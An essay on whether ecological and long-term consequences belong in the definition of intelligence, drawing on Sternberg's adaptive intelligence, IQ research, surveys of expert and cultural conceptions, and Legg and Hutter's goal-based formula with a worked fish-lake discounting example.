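# Whether ecological and long-term consequences belong in the definition of intelligence

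## What the disagreement is about

Intelligence usually means the mental abilities that let a person, an animal or a machine learn, reason, solve problems and cope with new situations, but researchers have never agreed on a definition. Most definitions in psychology and artificial intelligence (AI) are goal-directed, meaning they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals are. A smaller group of writers thinks the definition should also take account of consequences. In their view, a person, species or machine that damages other people, later generations or the living world is to that extent not intelligent, however cleverly it achieves its goals.

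Robert Sternberg, a psychologist at Cornell University, belongs to the smaller group. In *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021), he describes an employee who devises an industrial process that makes money for the employer and earns the employee a raise and a promotion, but also pollutes. Sternberg says the employee acted intelligently in the short term and for their own benefit. But he says they were not "adaptively intelligent", his term for intelligence that serves others and the world as well as oneself, because the result harms the environment, other people and the common good. Someone with the more usual view would call the employee's act intelligent without adding that qualification. Both sides can agree that the pollution is bad, but they differ over whether it counts against the employee's intelligence or against something else, such as their character.

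### Foresight, concern and outcome

Sternberg does not say what the employee knew or wanted, which matters because a definition under which pollution counts against intelligence might require any of three things. The first is foresight, which means predicting the effects of one's actions, including distant effects and effects on others. The second is concern, which means giving those predicted effects weight when choosing what to do. The third is outcome, which means how things actually turn out for oneself, others and the environment. Sternberg does not use this division, but it helps sort the claims in the dispute because each of the three can be present without the others.

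Suppose an employee did not know that a solvent would harm a river. It seemed harmless, nobody had tested its effect on fish, and the damage appeared twenty years later. The employee may have cared a great deal about the river. Whether this was a lapse of intelligence depends on whether a better thinker in the same job would have foreseen the damage. It was bad luck if no chemist could have known, but a mistake of thinking if an afternoon with the safety literature would have been enough. Even someone with a goal-directed definition of intelligence could call the second case a mistake of thinking, at least if the employee wanted a clean river.

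In another version of the case, the employee has the test results and correctly predicts that the fish will die, but lacks concern for the harm and goes ahead with the plan because the bonus matters more. The two kinds of definition really differ here, because the employee made no error of prediction and got the money they wanted.

Another employee foresees the harm, cares about it and designs a filter. Then the board cuts the filter from the budget, or a flood carries it off, and the river still dies. If intelligence requires a good outcome, this employee is less intelligent than an identical one at a firm whose board paid for the filter, which seems odd. A careless and greedy employee could also meet the requirement by luck, if they pick the cheapest solvent and it happens to be harmless.

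Sternberg uses more than one of these requirements. He judges the polluting process by its result. Later in *Adaptive Intelligence*, he says that behaviour lacks adaptive intelligence when it "willfully" makes life worse for present or future generations, which brings in what the person knew and wanted. He also tells teachers to grade students on their process of thinking and not the product, because many products have mixed outcomes, such as cars, which pollute the air but also get people places quickly. All three employees who polluted fail if they are judged by the result. Only the one who knew and went ahead fails if the test is wilfulness. If they are judged by their thinking, the designer of the filter passes, and the verdict on the employee who did not know depends on how hard they looked.

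One of the test problems in the same article illustrates what scoring the thinking involves. It asks what an adviser should find out before a venture-capital firm puts $5.5 million into a weight-loss supplement. In a three-month trial with 200 people, those who took the supplement lost 21 pounds on average, against one pound for those on a placebo. The sample answers raise side effects, addiction, safety for children, whether the effect fades after three months, and whether the people who need the supplement could afford it. These are mostly questions of foresight, and an adviser who cared about the customers would ask much the same ones as an indifferent adviser who feared lawsuits. A test of this kind can therefore show that someone thought of the harm, but it is much weaker evidence that the harm would have changed their decision.

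Some cases involve both a failure of foresight and a failure of concern. Sternberg considers the objection that only hindsight can show which behaviour was adaptive. He grants that this is sometimes so, but thinks that people more often can predict the harm and wish it away, as when officials hide a case of sexual harassment and trust that it will never come out. The equivalent in the factory is an employee who never orders the toxicity test because the result might be unwelcome. The employee fails to foresee the harm because of a lack of concern, and an observer may have trouble telling which failure to blame.

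### An ability and its use

On the usual view, intelligence is an ability, separate from what a person uses it for, just as a locksmith and a burglar may be equally good at opening locks. Sternberg (2019), in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, objects that a manager whose prestigious, well-paid job involves polluting the ocean would still count as intelligent by the ordinary criteria. He acknowledges the natural defence that greed, self-interest, ideology or short-term thinking caused the damage and intelligence played no part. He concedes that this might be largely correct if intelligence means what the tests measure. But he answers that adaptive intelligence by definition requires behaviour that helps the species, or at least one's own genes, to survive. This answer relies on the definition in dispute, so a critic could accept every fact he reports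 about pollution and still use the word "intelligence" for the ability alone.

### What IQ tests measure

An IQ test is a set of mental tasks, such as defining words, continuing a series of numbers or repeating digits backwards. The tester compares a person's total with those of other people the same age. By convention, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15 points, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

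The case for using a single number rests on the psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, however different the tests. The general factor, or g, is the statistical name for what the scores have in common. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes how John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century and found a general component in every one, which accounted for around 40 per cent of the differences in people's performance. Some of the rest comes from narrower abilities such as memory or speed, skill at the particular test, and whether the person is having a good day. It is still unknown why the scores go together.

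According to Deary and colleagues, intelligence test scores at age 11 correlate with national examination results at 16 by as much as 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation with performance at work is moderate. Scoring 15 points higher in youth is associated with a 20 to 25 per cent lower risk of early death and of many illnesses over the following decades. These outcomes all benefit the person who took the test. The employee could have excellent grades, a large salary and a long life, and none of those figures would reflect the polluted river. This doesn't mean that high scorers care less about rivers than other people do, since the usual checks on the tests did not measure that.

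### Goals, delay and shared resources

AI researchers tend to start from an agent, meaning anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Its goal is whatever it acts to bring about, which theorists often write as a score the agent tries to maximize. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for example, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Suppose an agent runs a firm and its score is the firm's profit. It may correctly predict that the firm's actions will kill fish and still ignore the deaths unless they lead to fines or lost customers. Under a goal-based definition, foresight therefore counts towards intelligence only when it concerns effects that change the score.

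Short-term thinking can mean failing to foresee later consequences, or foreseeing them and not caring about them. The second kind can be described in terms of discounting, which means giving a reward or cost less weight the later it arrives. Suppose a process earns a firm $200,000 today and will cost $1 million to clean up in fifty years. Two owners can predict this same future and do the arithmetic correctly, yet disagree about whether the process is a good deal. An owner who discounts at 5 per cent a year divides the cleanup bill by 1.05 for each year of delay, so it counts as about $87,000 today and the deal looks good. For an owner who discounts at 1 per cent, the bill counts as about $608,000 and the deal looks like a bad one.

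A shared-resource dilemma is a situation in which each user gains by taking more, but all lose if everyone does. Suppose ten factories share a lake, and each can save $100,000 a year by dumping its waste untreated, which does $20,000 of damage to every factory, itself included. Whatever the others do, a factory is $80,000 better off dumping than treating its waste. But when all ten dump, each saves $100,000 and suffers $200,000 of damage, so each ends up $100,000 worse off than if nobody had dumped. Better foresight alone does not solve the problem, since the owners may all foresee the damage and still dump. Concern for the others would solve it, and so would a rule with penalties. If the same owners deal with each other year after year, a selfish one may also hold back for fear of how the others will respond. Antibiotics, another of Sternberg's examples of human folly, present a similar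 problem, because a patient may gain from one more course of the drug, while overuse makes it useless for everybody.

### Why the choice matters

IQ scores already affect legal decisions. The US Supreme Court prohibited the execution of intellectually disabled people in 2002. It later held that states should consider other evidence in borderline cases because the tests have a margin of error, according to the news agency AP's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability* (2026). The prisoner in the Alabama case had five scores, from 72 to 78, according to the legal news site SCOTUSblog. In May 2026 the justices dismissed Alabama's appeal by five votes to four. *Hamm v. Smith Explained*, by the disability advocacy group The Arc, notes that they did not decide how courts should treat multiple scores.

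Sternberg supports his broader view of intelligence by citing the main American professional association's definition of intellectual disability, which requires significant limits in both intellectual functioning and everyday social and practical skills. The definition only partly supports him, because managing one's own daily life is very different from caring about later generations. If concern for others became part of intelligence, a callous person could count as less intelligent for that reason alone, which could lead to strange results in court.

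Schools face a milder version of the question. The OECD's *Agency in the Anthropocene* explains that the 2025 round of PISA, its international assessment of 15-year-olds, set out to measure how far students know about environmental issues, feel concern about them and can act on them. The OECD's *Students and the Environment* treats proficiency in environmental science as one pillar and attitudes, including how much students care, as another. In the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*, the knowledge results come from tasks, while a questionnaire covers awareness and beliefs. This approach comes close to separating foresight from concern. Sternberg would have teachers grade the two together, with marks for how far an answer serves the common good. In *History of the Theory of Adaptive Intelligence*, Sternberg (2021) wants adaptive intelligence to replace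 general intelligence as society's focus, or at least to supplement it.

For AI, the choice of definition affects what developers mean by a better system. If intelligence is skill at reaching goals, a company can make its systems more intelligent without making them more considerate, and has to work on consideration separately. If intelligence includes concern for consequences, a system that finishes its task by harming bystanders is less intelligent than its task score suggests. However, this second definition may lead people to assume that a system described as more intelligent is also safer.

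The disagreement also concerns how to rank the intelligence of different species. In *Adaptive Intelligence*, Sternberg asks why a species that destroys its own habitat should consider itself supremely intelligent, and he compares the dinosaurs' roughly 180 million years with 6,000 years of human civilisation. The comparison is uneven because dinosaurs were a large group of species, while civilisation is one species' way of life. Sternberg also doesn't think that lasting a long time is enough, since he does not count cockroaches among the more intelligent animals even though they have lasted longer than the dinosaurs did.

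### What kind of evidence could help

The disagreement is about more than word choice. People have some freedom to define intelligence as they please, but facts bear on how well a definition suits its purpose.

One kind of relevant fact is how people use the word "intelligent." If nearly everyone would call the employee who knew of the harm and went ahead intelligent but wicked, then a definition that makes that employee unintelligent changes the word's meaning, and its proponents need to justify the change. Such changes are sometimes justified, as when biologists stopped classifying whales as fish.

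Formal theory can show what a definition of intelligence implies, such as whether an agent with great skill at reaching goals could have any goal at all, but it cannot show that "intelligence" ought to mean skill at reaching goals.

Studies of behaviour can show whether ability and concern for ecological and long-term consequences go together in real people and machines. If they always did, both kinds of definition would apply to the same minds, and the choice between them would matter little. Even so, a correlation would not make concern part of intelligence. Height, for example, correlates with many kinds of success, as Sternberg notes in his criticism of IQ tests, but it is not part of intelligence.

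## How experts and ordinary people use the word

Experts who define intelligence in a sentence rarely mention its effects on other people. But when experts or ordinary people describe an intelligent person, they regularly mention social qualities. The employee with the polluting process fits most of the definitions well, but is a weaker match for the descriptions.

### What experts put in a definition

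In 1921, fourteen leading researchers told the *Journal of Educational Psychology* what they thought intelligence was. *An Investigation of the Content and Context of Social Intelligence* (Mauthe, 1989) lists their main answers as thinking abstractly, learning from experience, and adapting to new situations or to one's environment. *What is intelligence?* (Sternberg and Detterman, 1986) repeated the exercise with 24 experts, by the count of the reference publisher EBSCO. *Human Abilities* (Sternberg and Kaufman, 1998) reports that learning and adapting remained important, while the later contributors also stressed metacognition, which means understanding and controlling oneself.

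A symposium of a few prominent people doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree. To find out, Snyderman and Rothman mailed a questionnaire in 1984 to 1,020 people, most of them psychologists or specialists in educational research and testing, and 661 completed it. They published the results in 1987 as *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing*. Respondents marked which of 13 listed attributes they considered important elements of intelligence, and then which of those they thought the common tests failed to measure adequately.

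| Attribute | Experts who called it important (%) | Of those, share who thought tests measured it inadequately (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and abstract thought | 99 | 20 |
| Solving problems | 98 | 27 |
| Being able to gain knowledge | 96 | 42 |
| Adapting to one's environment | 77 | 75 |
| Creativity | 60 | 88 |
| Goal-directedness | 24 | 64 |
| Achievement motivation | 19 | 72 |

The 24 per cent for goal-directedness probably doesn't count against definitions of intelligence based on reaching goals. On a list next to "achievement motivation", the word suggests a habit of setting goals and sticking to them. Someone can deny that this habit is part of intelligence and still think that intelligence is skill at reaching whatever goals a person has.

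Fewer than one in five experts thought that the drive to achieve was part of intelligence, yet the experts on average rated its importance to performance on intelligence tests at 2.87 out of 4. They evidently distinguished between intelligence and the things that affect how well people use it. An expert who thinks this way could easily see concern for others the same way, as something that affects what people do with their intelligence.

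None of the 13 attributes was about effects on other people. Respondents could add attributes of their own, but no single addition came from more than 2 per cent of them. This is weak evidence that few experts in 1984 felt something social was missing, because people who fill in a 16-page questionnaire seldom write in extra answers.

The 52 experts who signed a statement that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson published in the 1990s didn't include anything social in their definition either. They described intelligence as a very general capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, grasping complex ideas and learning from experience. Lubinski (2004) cites the statement as a consensus in a field where verbal definitions usually lack one, but the signatures don't show how many other experts would have refused to sign. The definition requires some foresight, because planning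 involves predicting what one's actions will lead to, but it doesn't require concern about those consequences.

### One definition in 71

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains 71 definitions, of which 18 come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Only one, by the American psychologist George Stoddard, includes anything like benefit to others as a criterion, and none mentions later generations.

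Stoddard defined intelligence as the ability to undertake activities characterized by difficulty, complexity, abstractness, economy, adaptedness to a goal, social value and originality, and to keep them up when they demand concentration and resistance to emotion. He lists social value separately from adaptedness to a goal, so an activity can evidently reach its goal and still lack social value. The polluting process might do well on the other six characteristics and fail on this one.

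Even so, Stoddard's definition wouldn't clearly count against the employee. It concerns the ability to undertake valuable activities, and an employee who designs a polluting process may also be able to design a clean one. The definition also leaves open who judges social value, and the firm's shareholders could disagree with the people who fish in the river.

Three other definitions in the collection come close. Howard Gardner, the psychologist known for the theory of multiple intelligences, defined an intelligence as the ability to solve problems or create products that at least one culture values. But a culture can value things that harm it. For example, a town that depends on one factory may highly value the factory's process. Louis Thurstone wrote of controlling one's instincts to the advantage of "the individual as a social animal", and Anne Anastasi wrote of the abilities people need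 to survive and advance in a particular culture. In both of these definitions, the intelligent individual is the one who benefits.

Cyril Burt, a British psychologist, called intelligence a quality that is "intellectual and not emotional or moral" and said that testers try to exclude the effects of a child's zeal and industry. Ten of the AI researchers' 18 definitions, including Legg and Hutter's own, refer to goals or ends. The collection also includes Sternberg's earlier idea of successful intelligence, which he defined as skill in achieving whatever you want in life, within your own social and cultural setting. By that definition, the employee who got the raise and the promotion did well.

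The collection isn't a random sample. Legg and Hutter assembled it over several years from what they found, and they used the definitions' common features to support their own definition. Some dictionaries also copy from others. Someone who searched for social definitions could probably find more, but a somewhat different selection would be unlikely to reverse a count as lopsided as one in 71.

### What people expect of an intelligent person

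Asking people to describe someone intelligent gives a different result. *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980) describes one of the earliest studies of this kind. Researchers questioned 186 people who were studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains. The participants listed behaviours typical of intelligence, academic intelligence, everyday intelligence or unintelligence.

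Sternberg and three colleagues published the full study in 1981. According to Mauthe, they chose 98 of the behaviours and asked 122 lay people and 140 experts on intelligence to rate, from 1 to 9, how characteristic each was of an ideally intelligent person. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of items whose ratings tend to rise and fall together. The ratings from lay people and experts produced much the same three groups, which the researchers named practical problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence. Lay people's ratings for everyday intelligence also produced a group that the researchers called character.

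The social competence group for everyday intelligence has twelve items. Two, having a social conscience and being sensitive to other people's needs and desires, are clearly about concern for others. Accepting others for what they are may be a third. The rest include admitting mistakes, being on time for appointments, showing curiosity, thinking before speaking and acting, and judging well which information is relevant to a problem. So a person could have many of the twelve qualities without caring much about anyone.

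Experts' definitions seldom mention anything social, yet the experts still produced a group of social qualities. This is probably because the question asked about an *ideally* intelligent person. People who imagine such a person may add qualities they admire, whether or not they think those qualities belong to intelligence. Punctuality is an example, since few people would say that being late makes someone less intelligent.

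The psychologist Ulric Neisser, however, argued in 1979 that intelligence is nothing more than resemblance to people's idea of an intelligent person. If he was right, an employee without a social conscience is to that extent less intelligent, but so is the unpunctual mathematician. Anyone who wants to count social conscience but not punctuality needs a reason beyond the ratings.

*Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory* (Coane, Cipollini and colleagues, 2023) asked a more neutral question. In 2020, 402 young adults in the United States answered "what does being intelligent mean to you?" in their own words. They mentioned problem-solving and said that intelligence has many sides, but they emphasized knowledge most, which is closer to what dictionaries say. The wording of the question may not be the only reason for the difference, because these participants were young and answered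 four decades after the people at the railway station.

How much people associate intelligence with social qualities also depends on the age of the person they have in mind. In a 1984 study of Canadian and American teachers that Mauthe describes, the psychologist Prem Fry found that primary teachers rated social and verbal qualities highest, while college and university teachers rated reasoning and other cognitive qualities highest. Across all the teachers, cognitive qualities accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in their overall ratings of intelligent students, social qualities for 16 per cent and verbal qualities for 7 per cent. Children's own ideas of intelligence seem to change in a similar way as they grow older. When Steven Yussen and Paul Kane interviewed pupils in the first, third and sixth grades, the younger ones associated intelligence more with social behaviour, while the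 older ones defined it by academic knowledge.

### Concern, obedience or social skill

Researchers who work outside the West often find a larger social element in ideas of intelligence. For example, the psychologist Robert Serpell studied the word *nzelu* in a rural Chewa community in Zambia. According to Hunger for Culture's *Intelligence and Schooling*, a review of his work, he thought the word corresponds roughly to the English words wisdom, cleverness and responsibility. Chewa speakers also have separate terms for the clever and responsible sides, which they contrast in conversation and literature, but the full meaning of *nzelu* includes both.

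Sternberg and Kaufman report that the Chewa adults in Serpell's studies emphasised cooperativeness, social responsibility and obedience, and expected intelligent children to respect adults. The emphasis on cooperativeness and social responsibility seems to support the view that intelligence includes concern for others, but obedience can conflict with that concern. If a manager says to dump solvent in the river, an obedient employee does it, while an employee who cares about the people downstream may refuse.

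The same mixture appears elsewhere in Africa. The Baoulé of Côte d'Ivoire associate intelligence with service to family and community, but also with politeness and respect for elders. *Is non conformity weird*, a study of how adults judge children's competence, cites earlier fieldwork in Kokwet, Kenya, where helpfulness and obedience are both key to the meaning of *ngom*, the local word for intelligence. Helping one's family and neighbours is a fairly local form of concern, and people who value it wouldn't necessarily count harm to strangers, or to people born a century later, against someone's intelligence.

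People outside African villages also associate intelligence with obedience. The North American teachers in Fry's study associated it with sensitivity to others' needs, fairness, helpfulness, respect for law and order, respect for the judgement of adults, and being "diligent and anxious to please". Teachers have thirty children to manage, and this probably affects which children seem bright to them.

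Sometimes the social part of intelligence is mostly skill rather than concern for others. In Zimbabwe, the word *ngware* means being prudent and cautious, particularly in social relationships, and selfish people also have reason to be prudent and cautious. In Taiwan, Shih-ying Yang and Sternberg found five factors in people's conceptions of intelligence. One resembled the general factor in Western tests, and the others were interpersonal intelligence, intrapersonal intelligence (which concerns oneself), intellectual self-assertion and intellectual self-effacement. A person can be good at dealing with others, and at judging when to show off and when to keep quiet, without caring about anyone else's welfare.

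In one study, Americans separated social skill from concern for others. Martin Ford and Irene Miura asked 99 university students to describe the most socially competent person they could think of, and had 44 others sort the descriptions into groups. Responding to the needs of others and being socially responsible went into one group, while leadership, good communication and knowing how to get things done went into another. The students were describing social competence, not intelligence in general, but the result shows that when a study finds "social competence" to be part of intelligence, readers have to check the items under that label to learn whether it includes concern for others.

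Confucian philosophy offers the clearest case of concern being part of intelligence. Sternberg and Kaufman summarise its view of intelligence as emphasising benevolence, doing what is right and a lifelong enthusiasm for learning. Surveys of Chinese speakers are less consistent. Besides the five factors found in Taiwan, a 1994 study found nonverbal reasoning, verbal reasoning and rote memory, none of which is social. Sternberg and Kaufman think the samples, methods or dates may explain the discrepancy. A single survey cannot establish "the Chinese conception of intelligence".

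Conceptions of intelligence also vary within the United States. In San Jose, California, Lynn Okagaki and Sternberg found that Latino parents tended to emphasise social competence in describing intelligence, whereas Asian and Anglo parents put more weight on cognitive skills, as did teachers. The closer a group of parents' idea of intelligence was to the teachers', the better that group's children did at school. Sternberg and Kaufman interpret this as teachers rewarding the children who shared their view, although the groups may have differed in other ways that affected schoolwork.

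Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues (2001), in *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence*, studied a village in rural Kenya where people talk about intelligence mainly with four words. Other children, teachers and adults in the community rated children on these qualities, and the researchers compared the ratings with test scores and school marks. The qualities appeared to form two groups, one cognitive and the other social and emotional. Only the cognitive group correlated with scores on Western ability tests and with achievement in English and mathematics, and among the four words only *rieko* did. Western tests therefore seem to miss a good part of what people in this village mean when they call a child intelligent.

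### The living world

None of the conceptions described so far includes care for nature. The word "environment" appears often in the definitions, but it means the surroundings a person has to cope with. One dictionary definition in Legg and Hutter's collection includes using knowledge to "manipulate one's environment". The social competence items in the 1981 study include an interest in the immediate environment and the world at large, but this is curiosity rather than care for nature.

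*Perspectives on early childhood development in China* reports how parents, grandparents, teachers and other participants described an intelligent child under the age of six. They mentioned emotional intelligence most often. Some answers came slightly nearer to ecological concern by including an interest in nature and exploring it, but a child with that interest may still damage what they explore.

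Knowledge of the living world can count as intelligence. Sternberg and Kaufman report that in a part of Kenya where many children have parasitic infections, people think children who know which herbs to treat themselves with have an advantage. *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence* adds that children who scored well on a test of this knowledge tended to score lower on conventional intelligence tests. This ecological knowledge involves foreseeing how a plant will affect the person who takes it, but it doesn't require particular concern for the plant.

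### How far usage can settle the question

The fieldwork shows that people in several countries connected intelligence with responsibility, cooperation or service to the community long before Sternberg wrote about adaptive intelligence. This partly answers a possible objection to his broad definition, that it changes the meaning of an ordinary word. Sternberg (2019), in *Intelligence in Worldwide Perspective*, concludes that ideas of intelligence around the world share a core that is both cognitive and social-emotional. He has a stake in this conclusion and took part in much of the research behind it, but Serpell and others found a social element independently. Their findings don't extend to later generations or ecosystems, so Sternberg needs a different kind of argument for that part of his definition.

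Lists and ratings are also a poor test of the case that divides the two sides. An ideal person has every good quality, so describing one doesn't force anybody to choose between cleverness and concern. A better study would describe the employee who knows that the fish will die and goes ahead for the bonus, then ask whether this person is intelligent, and whether a colleague who refuses is more intelligent or equally intelligent but better in some other way.

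It is also unclear whether *nzelu* should be translated as "intelligence". If it covers wisdom, cleverness and responsibility, the Chewa may just have a broader word than English speakers, rather than a different theory of intelligence, and the Chewa term for the clever side may be a better match. Serpell asked parents to rank schoolchildren by *nzelu*, much as an English-speaking parent might rank them by intelligence. This supports the usual translation, since the two words are at least used in similar ways. Consulting a dictionary won't settle which match is right, because the disagreement is partly about what the English word includes.

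Even if everyone used "intelligence" in the broad sense, scientists could still adopt a narrow one. Physicists, for example, define work so that a porter who holds a heavy trunk still for an hour does none, though most people would still call it work.

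## Definitions built on achieving goals

AI researchers have defined "intelligence" as a quantity they can write as a formula, roughly as physicists did with "work". *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives one of the most general versions, a mathematical form of the definition "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula makes it possible to say how much foresight the definition requires and where concern for others could come in.

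### Agent, environment and reward

In Legg and Hutter's set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent can be anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far, including a program or a person pressing buttons. The environment is everything else, including the rule that determines when rewards arrive.

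One of their examples is a game with two 50-cent coins. Before the coins settle, the player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads, and keeps the dollar if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. This wins half the rounds, so its expected value, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their likelihood, is 50 cents a round. If the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

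Legg and Hutter use rewards for the same reason animal trainers do. Nobody can explain a goal to a rat in words, but a rat will learn a maze for food. In a narrow sense, every agent in this framework has the same goal, to collect as much reward as possible. In practice, the goal depends on what earns the reward, which could be a checkmate, a firm's profit or the number of fish left in a lake.

### The formula

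An agent's universal intelligence is the reward it can expect in each possible environment, added up over all of them, with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent π, and μ is one environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment over its whole future. The Σ means adding up the results for every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never total more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another counts about a thousandth as much.

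The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because intelligent people prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. In an IQ test, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula also produces those four numbers and continues with 58.

By this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence, because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible future and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI. Nobody can calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence either,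 because no program can compute K for every environment.

The formula uses expected reward, so luck doesn't count and the definition doesn't require a good outcome, even for the agent. Legg and Hutter describe a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. A player who says yes gets the note, so anyone sensible soon says yes every time. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and survive, but Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent answer, given what the player knows. By the same reasoning, the flood that carried away the employee's filter doesn't make the employee any less intelligent.

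### How far ahead an agent must look

Foresight raises an agent's score. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down on the next turn and gets sixteen times the reward it would have received for resting on that turn. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, while one that considers the next two climbs.

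The harder problem is how to compare early rewards with late ones, since which agent does better can depend on how many turns are counted. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a turn, and another that experiments for 80 turns, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 a turn. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 turns but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000.

The standard solution is geometric discounting, which multiplies a reward that arrives i turns from now by γ^i, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten turns away and as just over 0.004 if it is a hundred turns away. The agent's value in an environment is then

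V(π, μ) = expected value of (γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …) ÷ Γ

where r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second and so on. Γ is the sum γ + γ² + γ³ + …, and dividing by it keeps the result between 0 and 1.

An agent that discounts in this way has an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) turns, which is 20 turns when γ is 0.95 and 100 when it is 0.99. Legg and Hutter say the agent will not plan much further ahead than this. However, the horizon is a rule of thumb, and at a γ of 0.95, rewards beyond the twentieth turn still carry about 36 per cent of the total weight.

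Legg and Hutter reject any fixed horizon because some task will always need a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They also wanted a single definition of intelligence, and each value of the discount factor γ would give a different one. They consider replacing γ^i with 1/i², which makes an agent look further ahead as it gets older, much as they think people do.

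In the end, they drop discounting and require that an environment's rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is then the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …. They point out that the rewards now come with "the temporal preference already factored in". Whoever specifies the environment therefore decides how much a benefit in fifty years is worth compared with one today, and the agent has to work with that decision.

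Capping the total reward does not limit how far ahead an agent may need to plan. One of the environments could give its whole reward in the thousandth year, to any agent that has kept a lake alive until then. But when the total is capped, rewards must eventually dwindle. An environment can reward the welfare of the next thousand generations equally, by giving at most a thousandth of the maximum total for each, but no environment in the set can do this for all later generations.

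### A lake with 100 tonnes of fish

Imagine a lake with 100 tonnes of fish, where the stock grows by 5 per cent a year. An agent may take all the fish now, or take 5 tonnes at the end of each year for ever. Its reward is the weight of the catch, and it predicts everything correctly. With geometric discounting, the lasting harvest is worth

5γ + 5γ² + 5γ³ + … = 5γ/(1 − γ)

and the agent compares this with the 100 tonnes it could have today. (Dividing both by Γ would not change which is larger.)

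| γ | Effective horizon (years) | Value of the lasting harvest (tonnes today) | Choice with more reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 45 | Empty the lake |
| 0.95 | 20 | 95 | Empty the lake |
| 20/21 (about 0.952) | 21 | 100 | Either |
| 0.97 | 33 | 162 | Keep the fish |

The break-even point is 20/21, or 1/1.05, because at that value discounting cancels the growth of the stock. This is a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the same rate the first owner used in the earlier cleanup example.

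Every agent in the table has perfect foresight. The agent with a γ of 0.90 correctly predicts that the lake will be empty, and that after 21 years the harvests would have totaled more fish than it is taking now. Making this agent more intelligent in Legg and Hutter's sense would not save the fish, because emptying the lake is the correct solution to its problem. Keeping the fish would lower its score, since it would earn 45 instead of 100.

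With weights of 1/i², the agent's choice would depend on its age. It would empty the lake if the offer came in its first 20 years, and keep the fish if the offer came later.

Under the final version of the definition, each row becomes a separate environment. In one, the reward for a tonne of fish shrinks by 10 per cent a year, and in another by 3 per cent. Both qualify as environments once the rewards are scaled down so that their total stays below 1. An agent that can tell which lake it is in gets the highest score by catching all the fish in the first lake and preserving the stock in the second.

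The table leaves out the people who live by the lake. A village may depend on the fish, but if the agent's reward is its own catch, the villagers' hunger doesn't reduce that reward. When γ is 0.97, the village is safe only because its interests happen to match those of the patient agent. If a factory offered the equivalent of 170 tonnes of fish for permission to poison the water, the agent would accept.

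### When extinction pays

The mathematician Colin Clark obtained a similar result for real fishing and hunting. In *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, Clark (1973) showed that even a single owner with no rivals may profit from destroying a species, though overfishing is usually explained by boats competing for a shared resource. This can happen when even the last animals are worth more than they cost to catch and the owner's discount rate is high compared with the species' growth rate. The owner then does better to sell the animals and invest the money in something that grows faster.

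Clark concluded that this could apply to blue whales, which reproduce slowly. In the lake example, if the stock grew by only 2 per cent a year, the sustainable harvest would be 2 tonnes a year. Even at a γ of 0.97, all the future harvests together would be worth about 65 tonnes today, so the patient agent would empty the lake too.

Clark's result depends partly on his assumption that benefits rise in proportion to the catch. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, dropped this assumption and found that extinction still pays when the interest rate is higher than the species' growth potential, but only if the stock is small to begin with. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, considered species that need a minimum population to survive. She found that if the stock starts small enough, extinction is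 the more profitable plan at any discount rate, even for a very patient owner.

"Optimal" in this literature means maximizing the benefits included in the model. Under a goal-directed definition, an owner who works out that driving a species to extinction is profitable shows more intelligence than one who fails to see this and loses money. Sternberg would presumably say that neither owner is adaptively intelligent if both would destroy the species for profit.

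### What the formula leaves open about concern

Legg and Hutter note that a model that leaves out much of the environment can still be the best one for the agent's purposes if the missing parts don't affect the reward. The agent at the lake could therefore be perfectly intelligent without knowing that the village exists.

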